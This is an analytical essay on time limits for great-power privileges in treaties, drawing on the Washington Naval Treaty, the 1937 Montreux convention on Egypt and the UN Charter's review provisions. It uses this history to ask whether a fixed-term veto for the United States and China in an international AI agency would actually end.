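# Time limits on great-power privileges in treaties, and whether a temporary veto in an AI agency would end

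## How a treaty can put an end date on a privilege

Most treaties give every party the same rights, but some give the strongest parties more, such as a veto, extra votes, a bigger fleet, or separate courts for their citizens in another country. Weaker states dislike such terms, and stronger states have sometimes won their signatures by accepting a time limit or a later review. The UN Charter of 1945 gave five states a veto in the Security Council and provided for a later conference to review the Charter, which has never met. The Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), in force since 1970, let five states keep their nuclear weapons and had a first term of 25 years, but it became permanent in 1995.

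Some time limits on treaty privileges have worked. The separate courts for foreigners in Egypt closed in October 1949, as a treaty signed twelve years earlier had said they would. Such cases are a useful record for anyone drafting a new temporary privilege, such as a fixed-term veto for the United States and China in an international agency for artificial intelligence. Whether that veto would really end is mostly a political matter, but the mechanics of the clause come first because they determine what each side gets by refusing to agree.

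### The vocabulary

Here, a *privilege* is a right that a treaty gives only to states it names or defines. For example, the NPT allows only states that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967 to have nuclear weapons. A *holder* is a state that has the privilege. France, for example, is a holder of the Security Council veto.

A *veto* is one state's power to stop a decision that otherwise has enough votes to pass. A resolution in the UN Security Council normally needs nine of the fifteen votes, but a vote against it by any permanent member (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom or the United States) defeats it. Weighted voting can give a state the same power without calling it a veto. At the International Monetary Fund, amendments and changes to members' quotas need 85 percent of the votes, and the United States is the only country with a *blocking share*, meaning enough votes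 to stop them alone, according to *An overview of some international organisations, with their voting structures* (2026), a survey by the research group Forethought.

Drafters can limit how long a privilege lasts in several ways. A *sunset clause* ends a right, or a whole treaty, on a set date or event unless someone acts to keep it. The 1937 convention on Egypt contained one. A *review clause* requires or allows the parties to reconsider a rule, which stays in force in the meantime. The standard example is Article 109 of the UN Charter, which provides for a review conference that has never met. An *extension clause* sets out who decides whether something with an end date continues, and by what majority. The NPT's extension clause left that decision to a majority of its parties after 25 years. *Interim arrangements* are rules meant to apply only until a later agreement replaces them. The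 satellite organisation Intelsat began its work under such arrangements.

The last term is the *default outcome*, which is what happens under the treaty if the parties agree on nothing by the deadline. Two clauses with the same number of years can have opposite defaults. During the NPT negotiations, as *Networked Nonproliferation* recounts, Italy proposed a fixed term that would renew automatically for the same number of years, except for states that chose to withdraw at six months' notice. Italy's text would have kept the treaty in force if the parties did nothing, while the clause that the negotiators adopted required the parties to meet and make a decision.

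### Four questions to ask of any clause

1. What ends, the privilege alone or the whole treaty? If everything ends together, a state that wants to be rid of the privilege has to give up whatever it likes in the rest.
2. What happens if nobody acts? International conferences deadlock easily, and a state that likes the default can bring it about by doing nothing.
3. Who decides, and by what majority? A holder that needs half the members to extend its right can look for the cheapest half. If it needs all of them, one stubborn member is enough to finish the right off.
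4. Must the holder consent? Where it must, a date in the text is only an occasion to ask.

Two interwar treaties set end dates for opposite things, and both ended on schedule.

### Washington, 1922: the ratio and everything else

In February 1922 the United States, the British Empire, Japan, France and Italy agreed to abandon their programmes for building capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) and to build only replacements up to a ceiling. Article IV of the Washington Naval Treaty, as printed in *Conference on the Limitation of Armament* (Foreign Relations of the United States, 1922), set the ceiling at 525,000 tons each for the Americans and the British, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. The American, British and Japanese ceilings were in the ratio 5:5:3, as were their ceilings for aircraft carriers, at 135,000, 135,000 and 81,000 tons. The larger allowance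 was a privilege, in the sense above, that the United States and the British Empire held over Japan.

The treaty also barred its parties from acquiring a capital ship of more than 35,000 tons or mounting a gun of more than 16 inches on any capital ship. Article XIX froze fortifications and naval bases across much of the Pacific, including Japan's in Formosa and the Kuriles, Britain's in Hong Kong, and those of the United States in the Philippines and Guam, the American possessions that Japan had most reason to worry about.

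Two provisions dealt with time. Article XXI required the United States to arrange a conference eight years after the treaty took effect to review whether technical and scientific developments called for changes. Article XXIII kept the treaty in force until at least 31 December 1936. Any one power could end it for all five, on that date or later, by giving two years' notice. This was a minimum term with a right of exit rather than a sunset clause, because the treaty would have continued if no power had given notice.

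Japan gave notice on 29 December 1934, two days before the deadline. Saito, its ambassador in Washington, described the aim as "the discontinuance of the ratio system" in *The Japanese Ambassador (Saito) to the Secretary of State*. Japan had first asked the other powers to give notice jointly with it. None agreed, and Article XXIII did not require them to. The formal notice, reprinted in *Chronik der Staatsverträge* (1935), a German chronicle of treaties, is a single sentence.

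In *Press Release Issued by the Department of State, December 29, 1934*, the American Secretary of State, Hull (1934), acknowledged Japan's right to do this: "Any nation has the right not to renew a treaty." But he objected to the principle of equal armaments. He wanted nations to have equal security, and argued that equal armaments could not provide it when their defensive needs differed so much. Two years remained to negotiate a replacement, and Hull offered to use them.

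The ratio ended on 31 December 1936 even though its holders wanted it to continue, because their consent was not legally required. Article XXIII was therefore a strong clause by the test of consent. It was also crude, since Japan could not end the ratio without also ending the limits on ships and guns and the freeze on American bases. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 was more selective. Its Article 23, in the copy at the National Library of New Zealand, ended most of the treaty on 31 December 1936, tied certain rules on aircraft carriers to the life of the Washington treaty, and kept Part IV, on submarine warfare, in force "without limit of time". The Washington treaty's drafters could also have written a clause that ended the ratio but kept the freeze on bases, though it is hard to imagine the United States signing it.

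### Montreux, 1937: the courts alone

The capitulations were agreements dating from Ottoman rule that put citizens of certain foreign states in Egypt largely outside Egyptian courts and much of Egyptian law. Their own consuls tried some of their cases, and others went to the Mixed Courts, where foreign and Egyptian judges sat together. These courts opened in 1875 with a term of only five years, which the governments concerned then renewed about twenty times. The short term did not end the courts because the governments could renew it each time it expired.

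Egypt met the twelve powers that held capitulations there (counting the British Empire as one) at Montreux in 1937. The powers accepted "the complete abolition in all respects of Capitulations in Egypt" in Article 1 of the resulting convention (Statutes at Large, *Convention and protocol between the United States of America and other powers*, 1937). From 15 October 1937 the consular courts could take no new criminal, civil or commercial cases. A power could keep its consular court for matters of personal status, such as marriage, where its own national law applied, and could give up that jurisdiction early. The Mixed Courts would continue until 14 October 1949, when every unfinished case in either kind of court would pass to the Egyptian national courts at whatever stage it had reached.

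The length of this transition was one of the main disputes at the conference. Egypt first demanded twelve years and called the figure final, according to the British delegation's report in the British Library's *Egypt. Abolition of Capitulations in Montreux Conference and Convention 1937*. France countered with eighteen, divided into periods, and made no serious attempt to justify the number. Portugal and the United States supported Egypt, which suited Britain because it could now back twelve years without revealing an earlier private understanding on the figure. France also pressed for some permanent legal assurances. The convention did forbid Egypt to discriminate against foreigners in its legislation, but any protection beyond what international law already required lasted only for the transition.

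During those twelve years the Mixed Courts had more work than before because they inherited the jurisdiction of the consular courts, according to another page of the British Library file. During the Second World War, Egypt's government set up military tribunals under martial law, which tried some British civilians whom the convention had reserved for the Mixed Courts. By October 1945 the tribunals no longer existed and the Mixed Courts had regained criminal jurisdiction over British civilians, according to a minister's statement to the House of Commons in Hansard's *HC Deb 17 October 1945 vol 414 c1149* (1945). The interruption did not lengthen the transition, and the courts closed in October 1949.

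Here the privilege ended but the convention stayed in force, and foreigners remained subject to Egyptian law under it. No vote was needed in 1949, and the powers did not have to confirm what they had accepted in 1937. If they had wanted more time, they would have needed a new agreement with Egypt, which had the least reason to give them one. Egypt also had a practical advantage, because the courts sat on its territory and its own judges were ready to take over the files.

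The clause probably deserves less credit than the dates suggest. By 1937 the powers had accepted that the capitulations must go, and gave as their reason in the convention's preamble that the capitulations no longer suited the country Egypt had become. Britain, the most important of these powers in Egypt, had committed itself in its 1936 treaty of alliance to a revision. A power that has accepted the end of its privilege and is bargaining over the timetable is much easier to hold to a date than one that hopes to keep the privilege. Still, the same courts had lasted through six decades of renewable terms, and they closed at the end of the term that had no provision for renewal.

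### One bargain under three clauses

An invented example separates the effect of the clause from the effect of the parties' preferences. Suppose an agency has one member with a veto and nine without, and the nine bargain as a bloc. The time limit on the veto is about to expire. Each side has given every possible outcome a score, including a compromise in which the veto covers only a few subjects.

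| Result | Value to the holder | Value to the others |
|---|---|---|
| Full veto | 8 | 3 |
| Narrow veto | 7 | 6 |
| No veto | 4 | 8 |
| No treaty | 0 | 0 |

These scores stay fixed. Only the clause changes, and any departure from the default needs the agreement of both sides.

Under *automatic lapse of the veto*, there is no veto if talks fail, and the scores are 4 for the holder and 8 for the others. The holder would much prefer a narrow veto, but granting one would lower the others' score from 8 to 6, so they refuse and the veto ends.

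Under a *review with the veto continuing*, the full veto stays in place if the parties fail to agree, which gives the holder 8 points and the others 3. The others propose the narrow veto, which would double their score and lower the holder's by one point. The holder has no reason to give up even that point, so the full veto stays. Neither clause produces the narrow veto, although it has the highest total score in the table.

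With *lapse of the whole treaty*, each side gets 0 if they fail to agree. Both prefer any of the three results to nothing, so the default alone does not determine which one they choose. A common solution in bargaining theory, proposed by the mathematician John Nash, is to choose the result with the largest product of the two sides' gains over the default. That product is 24 for the full veto (8 × 3), 42 for the narrow one (7 × 6) and 32 for none (4 × 8), so the parties settle on the narrow veto.

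So the same preferences yield no veto, a full veto or a narrow veto, depending on what happens when talks fail.

Suppose next that the parties can compensate each other with money or with concessions elsewhere. They then choose the narrow veto under every clause, because it gives them the most total value to share, and the clause determines who compensates whom. If they split the gain from agreement equally, the holder ends with 4.5 points under automatic lapse, after giving the others 2.5. Under the review clause it ends with 9, because the others give it 2 to accept the narrower right. Under lapse of the whole treaty, each side ends with 6.5. A holder may well give up part of its veto at a review conference and end up better off.

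The voting rule also affects how much compensation the holder must offer to extend its veto. Under automatic lapse, restoring a narrow veto leaves the nine other members 2 points worse off in total, or about 0.22 each. If all nine must agree, the holder has to offer at least 2 points of compensation. If six votes out of ten are enough to extend the veto, the holder needs only five of the nine, and can win their votes with a little over 1 point while the other four get nothing.

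So far we have assumed that the holder needs the treaty. If the holder would instead score 5 on its own after the treaty lapsed, while the others would still score 0, it would prefer no agency to an agency without a veto, which is worth 4 to it. If it would score 7.5 on its own, even an agency with the narrow veto would be worse for it than no agency, and the others would have to offer the full veto or lose the treaty. A clause that ends everything at once therefore gives more bargaining power to whichever side can best do without the treaty, which is often the side with the privilege.

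The same change weakens the automatic lapse if the holder is free to withdraw. A holder that can get 5 points outside the agency would leave on the day its veto ended. If the agency is worthless without the holder, the other members will expect this and offer it a narrow veto, which leaves them with 6 points instead of 0. An end date removes the veto of a holder that would rather stay without it than leave, but with any other holder it leads to a new negotiation.

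### Why states choose fixed terms

The political scientist Barbara Koremenos, who has the most developed theory of the subject, argues that a powerful state, and not only a weak one, can want an end date because neither side knows how the agreement will turn out.

*Loosening the Ties that Bind* (Koremenos 2001) presents a formal model in which states are unsure how an agreement will divide the gains between them and find out by living under it. A limited term followed by renegotiation lets them use what they have learned, and limits the loss to a state that finds it made a bad bargain. The greater this uncertainty, the more attractive a limited term becomes. Noise, meaning ups and downs in the results that the agreement did not cause, makes a limited term less attractive. When there is a lot of noise, the parties learn little from some years of experience about whether the terms were good,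 so renegotiation is less worth the effort.

The clearest case involves a privilege of sorts, the export quotas in the International Coffee Agreement of 1962, which also determined each exporting country's voting weight. Brazil and Colombia wanted to lock in their dominance, while African producers, whose output was growing fast, wanted room to increase their share. According to Koremenos (2019), in *Duration ≠ Seriousness of Commitment*, the limited term broke the deadlock because every exporter could accept the quotas for a few years. The parties changed the distribution in 1968, 1976 and 1983, and Brazil's share of the total export quota fell from 39.2 percent in the first agreement to 30.8 percent in the 1983 one. A series of expiring treaties thus weakened a strong state's position, but this took two decades, and Brazil still had a very large share of exports and votes.

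*Contracting around International Uncertainty* (Koremenos 2005) is the main statistical test of when states choose a finite duration for their agreements. Using a random sample of international agreements on economics, the environment, human rights and security, it found strong evidence that states do so more often when uncertainty is high and when they are averse to risk, and less often when a finite duration is burdensome. Fixed terms are also common. In the later and larger sample behind Koremenos's book *The Continent of International Law* (2016), over 80 percent of economic agreements and just over half of environmental ones had a termination date.

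An end date can also make an agreement easier to reach. The research note *Do Finite Duration Provisions Reduce International Bargaining Delay?* (2014) found, again in a random sample across issue areas, that negotiations over agreements with no end date lasted twice as long. States fight harder over terms they expect to last longer. This fits the history of privileges well. An end date on a veto or quota may be what gets a treaty signed, but it is not evidence that the privilege will end on that date.

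The 2005 study does not test that either. It examines the choice of a term at drafting, and its data suit that purpose. *The Continent of International Law* (Koremenos 2009), a working paper on how the project collects its data, explains that coders work from the text of each agreement and count an agreement once even if the parties extend it. A treaty that expired on time and one that its parties kept extending would therefore each enter the sample as a single agreement with a finite term. The study also measures the duration of whole agreements, so its finding about fixed terms does not automatically apply to a sunset clause on one state's veto inside a permanent treaty.

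The theory is also hard to apply to privileges. Learning helps when the parties do not yet know who will gain, as in 1962, when nobody could be sure how much coffee Kenya or Ivory Coast would be exporting ten years later. But a state that holds a veto usually knows from the start that it will want to keep it, and the states without one know that they will still resent it. For them, the end date is more a way to postpone the argument than a way to learn, and they hope to have a better bargaining position when the date arrives.

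## San Francisco, 1945: a review promised to states that disliked the veto

The states that objected to the Security Council veto in 1945 could not defeat it, so many of them tried to ensure that the question would be reopened later. Fifty states met at San Francisco from April to June of that year to finish the UN Charter. They worked from a draft that already included the veto, written by the conference's sponsors, which were all the permanent members except France. According to *Reviewing the United Nations Charter* (Finkelstein, 1955), most of the other delegations "resented the implication of permanent inferiority". They accepted that some veto was necessary, but feared that the Charter let the five permanent members use it too widely.

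Australia led an attempt to stop permanent members from vetoing the Security Council's efforts to settle disputes by conciliation. Its foreign minister, H. V. Evatt, reported in a cable home on 13 June that the amendment had lost by 20 votes to 10, with 15 abstentions (Evatt 1945, *Evatt to Chifley*). He took the count as evidence of general sympathy because the abstainers included Belgium, Canada, India and others that had declared support for the Australian position. The count is at least as good evidence that sympathetic governments would not vote against the great powers on this subject.

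The sponsors also insisted that every permanent member must ratify any amendment to the Charter, including one that narrowed the veto. This made the smaller states' defeat matter more, because no later majority, however large, could take away a permanent member's veto without that member's consent. The smaller states therefore asked for a review conference with a fixed date, and many of them wanted the conference itself to decide how its amendments would take effect.

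### The fight over a date

The sponsors' joint text allowed for a review conference but set no date, and calling one required a three-quarters vote of the Assembly. Canada proposed holding one within five to ten years. By 4 June a subcommittee was about to vote on the Canadian amendment, and the five powers expected to lose, according to the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Fifteenth Five-Power Informal Consultative Meeting on Proposed Amendments* (1945). Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet ambassador, wanted to defend the joint text anyway, and remarked that the five had lost votes before and still held to their position. Lord Halifax, the British ambassador, was ready to make concessions. He saw three choices: risk defeat, agree on concessions at once, or let each power act separately. The American Secretary of State, Edward Stettinius, suggested another postponement while they waited for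 Moscow.

The Americans had already decided that they could give way on how to call a review conference. The U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Sixth Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945) record that they would accept a two-thirds vote of the Assembly and did not feel strongly about a fixed date. Everyone knew this, which weakened their bargaining position. Hamilton Fish Armstrong, the adviser who handled the subject in committee, complained that "the bloom had been taken off the peach".

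They would not give way on ratification. On 8 June the subcommittee discussed a Mexican proposal on how a review conference would vote and how its amendments would enter into force. Armstrong warned that the United States would not ratify the Charter if it let such a conference change the responsibilities of the major powers. Lester Pearson of Canada then asked the subcommittee not to vote on the proposal. The next morning Leo Pasvolsky, the State Department's chief planner for the new organisation, told the American delegation that the United States could not join without the power to control amendments. Both statements appear in the U.S. State Department's *Minutes of the Sixty-Seventh Meeting of the United States Delegation* (1945).

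At that meeting Harold Stassen, one of the delegates, began by opposing any date for a conference because the states pressing hardest for one thought the Charter inadequate. He was particularly annoyed with Australia and Belgium, whose representatives had been saying in the cloakrooms that their governments could not join unless the Charter provided adequately for its own revision. He had replied that if they could not accept the Charter, they should leave San Francisco.

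Within the hour, however, Stassen proposed a package that included a date for considering a review conference. The United States would support a right to withdraw from the organisation and the return of provisions on expulsion and suspension, but would stand firm on the veto over ratification. It would also support putting the question of whether to hold a review conference on the Assembly's agenda in the tenth year, which left the conference itself without a fixed date. Nelson Rockefeller, who dealt with the Latin American delegations, expected some opposition but was sure that the Americans could handle it.

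Canada, now joined by Brazil, tried again to have the Charter guarantee a conference. The historian Heidi Tworek, in an account for the UN Foundation, dates their joint amendment to 14 June and the vote to the following day. According to Tworek, Canada's delegates worried less about the veto than Australia's did because they believed the five permanent members might change their views on it. They wanted a document like the American constitution, with regular opportunities for revision. Colombia's foreign minister, Alberto Lleras Camargo, was even willing to let the five keep a veto over amendments, and argued that many countries would support the Charter much more readily if it promised a conference. Twenty-three delegations voted for the amendment and seventeen against. It needed two-thirds of the 40 votes cast, or 27, so it failed by four.

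### Articles 108 and 109 step by step

The Charter can be amended with or without a conference. Article 108, printed with Article 109 in the United Nations' *Chapter XVIII*, covers amendments that the General Assembly adopts itself. Article 109 covers a general conference to review the Charter, and provides two ways of calling one. This is how the rules stood in 1945:

| | Vote to call a conference | Vote on an amendment | Ratification |
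|---|---|---|---|
| Article 108 | No conference needed | Two-thirds of the Assembly's members | Two-thirds of UN members, including all permanent members |
| Article 109(1), at any time | Two-thirds of the Assembly's members and any seven Council members | Two-thirds of the conference | The same |
| Article 109(3), tenth session | A majority of the Assembly's members and any seven Council members | Two-thirds of the conference | The same |

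No veto applies to calling a conference, because the Charter of 1945 required the votes of "any" seven Council members. Most of the Council's other important decisions needed seven votes that included those of the permanent members. The Council then had eleven members, six of them elected, so the elected members and one permanent member could approve a conference over the objections of the other four. All five permanent members together could still block it, because only six votes would remain.

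The permanent members later lost even that joint power. The UN enlarged the Council to fifteen members, ten of them elected, and raised the number of Council votes required under Article 109(1) from seven to nine, as the United Nations' *Amendments to Articles 23, 27, 61, 109* explains. Nine elected members can now supply all of those votes. Article 109(3) still requires seven.

Each member has one vote at the conference, which can recommend a change by a two-thirds vote. A permanent member can be outvoted at every stage up to this point. But the recommendation takes effect only when two-thirds of the UN's members, including every permanent member, have ratified it through their own constitutional procedures. In the United States, ratification requires a two-thirds vote in the Senate, so an American government could vote for an amendment at the conference and still fail to ratify it.

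A permanent member can block an amendment by not ratifying it, without having to vote against it or explain itself. Article 109 sets no deadline after which failure to ratify would count as consent, so by default the Charter stays as it is, including the veto. This is also why the sponsors could accept having no veto over the calling of a conference, which could embarrass them but not bind them.

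A conference also does not make an amendment easier to pass. A two-thirds majority of states that could carry a proposal there could normally adopt it in the Assembly under Article 108, in any year, and the proposal would then face the same ratification test. The difference is political, because a conference opens the whole Charter to negotiation at once, so that states can trade one change for another, and it makes a permanent member's refusal more conspicuous.

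Paragraph 3 was the concession to the states that had wanted a date. If no conference had met before the Assembly's tenth annual session, the proposal to call one would go on that session's agenda without any state having to raise it. A simple majority of the Assembly's members could then approve it, which meant 26 of the UN's 51 original members instead of 34. The requirement for seven votes in the Council did not change. The automatic agenda item applied only to the tenth session, so the Charter did not provide the regular opportunities for revision that Canada had asked for. At that session, in 1955, the Assembly approved a conference in principle but set no date.

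In notes to the 1955 article, Finkelstein records two lawyers' doubts about whether the ratification veto covered everything a review conference might do. Jacob Robinson asked whether putting the ratification rule in paragraph 2, before the paragraph on calling a conference, made it less clear that the rule applied to a conference called under paragraph 3. Hans Kelsen reportedly questioned whether the limits on amendment applied to changes to the amending procedure itself. If they did not, a conference could first abolish the ratification veto and then, under the new rule, abolish the veto in the Council.

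John Foster Dulles, who had advised the American delegation in 1945 and was by then Secretary of State, rejected Robinson's reading before a Senate subcommittee in 1954. The text supports Dulles. In paragraph 3, "such a conference" refers to the conference already described, and the ratification rule covers "any alteration of the present Charter", a phrase wide enough to include alterations to Articles 108 and 109. The negotiations also support him. The Americans had threatened to stay out of the organisation over the ratification veto, so they are unlikely to have then accepted a clause that let a conference remove it.

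### Permission to leave

The smaller states could not force an amendment through, but they could still ask for a right to withdraw. The Covenant of the League of Nations had allowed a member to leave on two years' notice, and had dealt separately with members that rejected an amendment. The sponsors wanted no withdrawal clause in the Charter. In May a committee decided to leave withdrawal out of the Charter and include an explanatory statement, partly the work of the Belgian delegate Henri Rolin, in its report. In it, the committee conceded that withdrawals would become inevitable if the organisation proved unable to keep the peace, or could do so only at the expense of law and justice.

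The dispute over amendments reopened this compromise. Rockefeller told the American delegation on 9 June that Ecuador, for one, had changed its position on withdrawal because the major powers insisted on their veto over ratification. Britain now favoured a sentence allowing a state to leave if the UN passed an amendment that the state could not accept. The Soviet Union wanted a similar provision in the Charter and was willing to accept a general right to withdraw.

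Senator Arthur Vandenberg saw a flaw in tying withdrawal to unacceptable amendments. The United States could block any amendment it disliked, so it would never be able to use the clause, while other nations could. Vandenberg preferred a general right to leave. He mocked Rolin's text by reading it aloud to the delegation with "an outburst of histrionics", according to the U.S. State Department minutes of 9 June. The delegation applauded and authorised Pasvolsky to draft a withdrawal clause, although he thought one would weaken the organisation.

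The Charter included no such clause. The conference kept the explanatory statement and added two grounds for leaving, both about amendments. A member would not be bound to stay if an amendment that it had not agreed to and could not accept changed its rights and obligations. The same applied if the Assembly or a review conference accepted an amendment by the necessary majority but the amendment was not then ratified.

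The second ground was the smaller states' only answer to the ratification veto. If a permanent member blocked a popular amendment, the states that supported it would have a recognised reason to leave. The statement's legal force is less certain. Senator Tom Connally told the delegation that a statement in a committee report would have no legal validity. Dulles thought the Charter's silence on withdrawal was enough to permit it.

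Withdrawal was a weak threat in any case. Pasvolsky pointed out that the new organisation, unlike the League, would have authority to act towards states outside it, so a state that left might be subject to decisions it no longer had a voice in. Its departure would also leave the veto in place, whereas Japan's exit from the Washington Naval Treaty had ended the ratio for everybody. Only a mass departure, or the loss of members the five badly wanted to keep, would have put much pressure on them.

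### Did anyone promise an end to the veto?

Campaigners for Charter reform often describe Article 109 as a broken promise. Shahr-yar Sharei argues in *United Nations charter reform and the unfulfilled promise of San Francisco* (Democracy Without Borders) that American representatives pacified critics of the veto by offering a mechanism for later reform. Sharei adds that the founders and all the signatories expected a conference by the tenth session, and cites a provision that one be held no later than 1955.

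Stassen's package was meant to quiet the veto's critics, partly by offering them an agenda item in the tenth year. The Charter guaranteed that the question of a conference would come up then and that the Assembly could approve one by a simple majority, but it did not require a conference by 1955. The delegations knew the difference, because Canada and Brazil had asked them for a guaranteed conference and had not won enough votes.

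People expected much more than the text promised. Time magazine, reporting on the closing days at San Francisco, listed among the conference's decisions a future constitutional convention "to review and amend the charter within ten years". Readers would have thought both the convention and the amendments were settled. Many delegates probably expected a conference to meet, since a majority of those voting had wanted to make it compulsory. But Sharei's "all" goes too far, because seventeen delegations had voted against a guaranteed conference.

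The promises gave even less sign that the veto would end. The Canadians hoped that the five powers would change their minds, but had not been told that they would. Lleras Camargo was prepared to let the five veto amendments that could remove their veto. Armstrong told the subcommittee that the United States would stay out if a review conference could alter the major powers' responsibilities. When Rockefeller asked what to tell the Latin American governments, he was advised to stress that the United States could not join without a veto over amendments.

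These minutes are informal notes of one delegation's meetings and do not cover every private conversation with a wavering government, so someone may have hinted that the veto would not last forever. Such a hint would have contradicted what the Americans were telling the subcommittee, and no government could have enforced it under Article 109.

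## The Charter review conference that was approved and never met, 1947 to 2026

Critics of the veto sought changes before the Assembly's tenth session. In 1946 Cuba proposed a general conference to revise the Charter, and in 1947 Argentina asked for one "to amend the privilege of the veto". That same year China, itself a permanent member, wanted the Assembly to recommend that all five permanent members give up the veto in proceedings on the peaceful settlement of disputes. Australia had tried and failed to achieve this at San Francisco. China proposed a joint declaration, which would have needed the agreement of all five but, unlike an amendment, would not have needed ratification.

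None of these proposals produced a conference or changed the Charter's veto provision. The Assembly discussed amending the veto at each of its first three sessions and adopted a resolution each time, as Al-Shallchy (1967) recounts in *Les travaux des Nations Unies en vue de la révision*, a history of the UN's work on Charter revision.

By 1953 governments were preparing for the General Assembly's tenth session, in 1955, when a simple majority of the Assembly could call a review conference. Costa Rica and Egypt proposed a fifteen-member committee that would send governments a questionnaire and report by June 1955. Six other states, including Argentina and Canada, wanted to invite governments to submit preliminary views. According to a report to the UN General Assembly (1953) from its legal committee, some delegations opposed all such proposals as indirect attempts to abolish the veto. They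 doubted that anyone would propose such long and costly preparations without intending to revise the Charter. In the end the Assembly requested only documents on how states had drafted and applied the Charter. These included the *Repertory of Practice of United Nations Organs*, which the United Nations still describes as an essential tool and which was first meant to help the Assembly decide in 1955 whether to call a conference.

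### What Washington wanted in 1955

The United States had refused in 1945 to join an organisation whose amendments it could not block. Ten years later it was keener on reviewing the Charter than any other permanent member. The US State Department's *Questions pertaining to the projected United Nations Charter review conference* lists memoranda that American officials had been writing on the subject since March 1953. The government had announced that its main aim was to end the veto over the admission of new members, a change the Soviet Union and its allies would not accept.

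The US State Department's *Position Paper Prepared in the Bureau of International Organization Affairs* set out a cautious plan for the General Assembly's tenth session. The Assembly would decide in principle to hold a conference, leave the date and place open, and appoint a commission to report a year later. Officials did not want the conference before 1957 because 1956 was an election year. They hoped that small and middle-sized states would sponsor the resolution and that the debate would avoid the substance of review, on which the United States had no firm positions yet.

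The officials knew that other governments expected the Soviet Union to refuse to ratify any change to the veto. They still thought world opinion might persuade it to ratify a few other amendments, and that a conference could reach some useful agreements on procedure without amending the Charter. They believed even a conference that changed nothing would be worthwhile, because it would show how flexible the Charter already was and which new commitments states would not accept.

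Few other governments were as interested. Outside the Soviet bloc, Britain and France most strongly opposed deciding on a conference that year. Other Commonwealth and West European members had reservations too, as did the Scandinavians and the "neutralist" states, which sided with neither bloc. They generally thought the UN's weaknesses came from its members' policies, which a conference could not fix, and some worried that a conference would increase tension with the Soviet Union and within the West.

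They also doubted that the conference could achieve much. Most members did not want new commitments on security. Anti-colonial and poorer countries wanted amendments on economic, social and colonial questions. But according to the paper, it was unlikely that all the permanent members would ratify these, "quite aside from the USSR", so the Western powers were also expected to block them.

No permanent member could veto the calling of a review conference, but each could block an amendment by refusing to ratify it. Most of the changes that might have justified a conference had at least one permanent member against them, so the ratification veto discouraged a conference before anyone had voted on an amendment.

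### "At an appropriate time"

In September 1955 British diplomats gave the Americans a draft resolution saying it would be desirable to hold a conference "at an appropriate time". An eleven-member committee would report once it could recommend a date, and no later than the fifteenth session, in 1960. Under the firmer American counter-draft, in the US State Department's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Mission*, the resolution would have decided that a conference "should be held" and given a seventeen-member commission one year to recommend a date, though it could also recommend putting the date off.

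The resolution that reached the Assembly combined the American and British positions. It provided that a conference "shall be held at an appropriate time", which was the decision in principle the Americans wanted. A committee would report to the twelfth session, in 1957, on when and where to hold it. The British wording, "at an appropriate time", would let the committee recommend delay for as long as members wanted it. Britain and the United States sponsored the resolution with Canada, Ecuador, Iraq and Thailand, and Uruguay joined them later.

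The British delegate, Pierson Dixon, assured the Assembly on 21 November that there was "no danger of being rushed into a review conference", according to the record of the UN General Assembly (1955). The committee could report in 1957 that the time had not come. India's delegate, Krishna Menon, wanted to replace "shall" with "might" so that the committee could also consider whether to hold a conference at all. He feared pressure for a review at a bad moment, but pointed out that the wording set no date: "That time may be in 100 years; it may be in two years".

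Some of the states that had fought for a conference in 1945 had become wary of it, as another record of the UN General Assembly (1955) shows. Canada had wanted a guaranteed conference within ten years, but its delegate now asked for more time and thought the UN might not need any great changes. Iraq's delegate called a review urgent, recalling that most states at San Francisco had wanted a UN without a veto, but he accepted that conditions in 1955 were wrong for a review.

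Belgium argued for delay because of a more specific worry. In 1945 its delegate had helped to write a statement on withdrawal, which was the smaller states' answer to the ratification veto. If a conference adopted an amendment and a permanent member then refused to ratify it, disappointed members could cite the statement and leave. The Belgian delegate warned that this could break up the UN.

Sweden made the strongest case against deciding anything. Its delegate, Holmbäck, saw no urgent need for a conference, since members could propose single amendments under Article 108 at any session. He predicted that the Assembly would postpone the conference in 1957, "and perhaps several times". He also argued that a decision in principle would only create legal trouble later, when members would disagree about the majority needed to set a date.

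Syria proposed deleting the decision to hold a conference and having the committee study whether a review was desirable instead. The Assembly rejected the deletion by 35 votes to 14, with 9 abstentions. Denmark, Iceland, Norway, Sweden and India were among the 14. The Assembly then adopted the paragraph containing the decision by 45 votes to 13, and the whole of resolution 992 (X) by 43 votes to 6, with 9 abstentions. The six votes against came from the Soviet Union, Byelorussia, Ukraine, Poland, Czechoslovakia and Syria. The Soviet, Polish and Czechoslovak delegates said they would not take part in the committee, which by then included every member of the UN.

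The Security Council agreed to the conference on 16 December 1955 by nine votes to one, with the Soviet Union against and France abstaining, according to the voting record of the UN Security Council's *Security Council resolution 110 (1955)*. The Soviet vote did not count as a veto because Article 109(3) required only the votes of any seven members. Losing the vote did the Soviet Union little harm, since it could still block any change a conference proposed by refusing to ratify it.

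Article 109(3) set a deadline for considering a review conference, and the General Assembly met it in 1955 by approving a conference without setting a date. The Charter placed the question on the agenda automatically only once, so the only remaining deadline was for the committee's report in 1957, and a majority could extend it. Without further action, the conference would still not meet and the veto would stay as it was, but members could now cite the resolution in response to complaints.

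### The committee that never fixed a date

The committee met on 3 June 1957 and voted that day to recommend that it continue, by 67 to none with 9 abstentions, according to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1957). The committee proposed to report again by the fourteenth session, in 1959. The resolution did not suggest a date for the conference or a way to decide when circumstances were favourable.

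The Assembly kept the committee going in 1957, 1959, 1961, 1962, 1963 and 1965. Governments could vote for this without opposing a conference, so it was acceptable both to those that wanted one and to those content to wait indefinitely.

When the committee met in September 1967, its rapporteur, Kurt Waldheim of Austria, proposed keeping it in existence with no date for its next report and having it meet when a member asked. Canada's delegate asked whether one state could summon the whole committee. The chairman explained that any state could apply to the Secretary-General, who would consult the members and call a meeting if they found it desirable. The Soviet delegate, whose government had at first boycotted the committee, said that the main task was to make states comply with the Charter and that nothing justified a review. The draft passed with no votes against and seven abstentions, according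 to the UN General Assembly's *Report of the Committee on Arrangements for a Conference* (1967).

The Assembly adopted the recommendation without a vote on 5 December 1967, according to its entry for the resolution on the committee's report. This removed the last recurring deadline, which had required delegates to renew the postponement every year or two. After 1967, anyone who wanted to revive the subject would have had to persuade the Secretary-General and the other members. The committee's work lapsed in practice, although the Assembly had formally kept it in existence.

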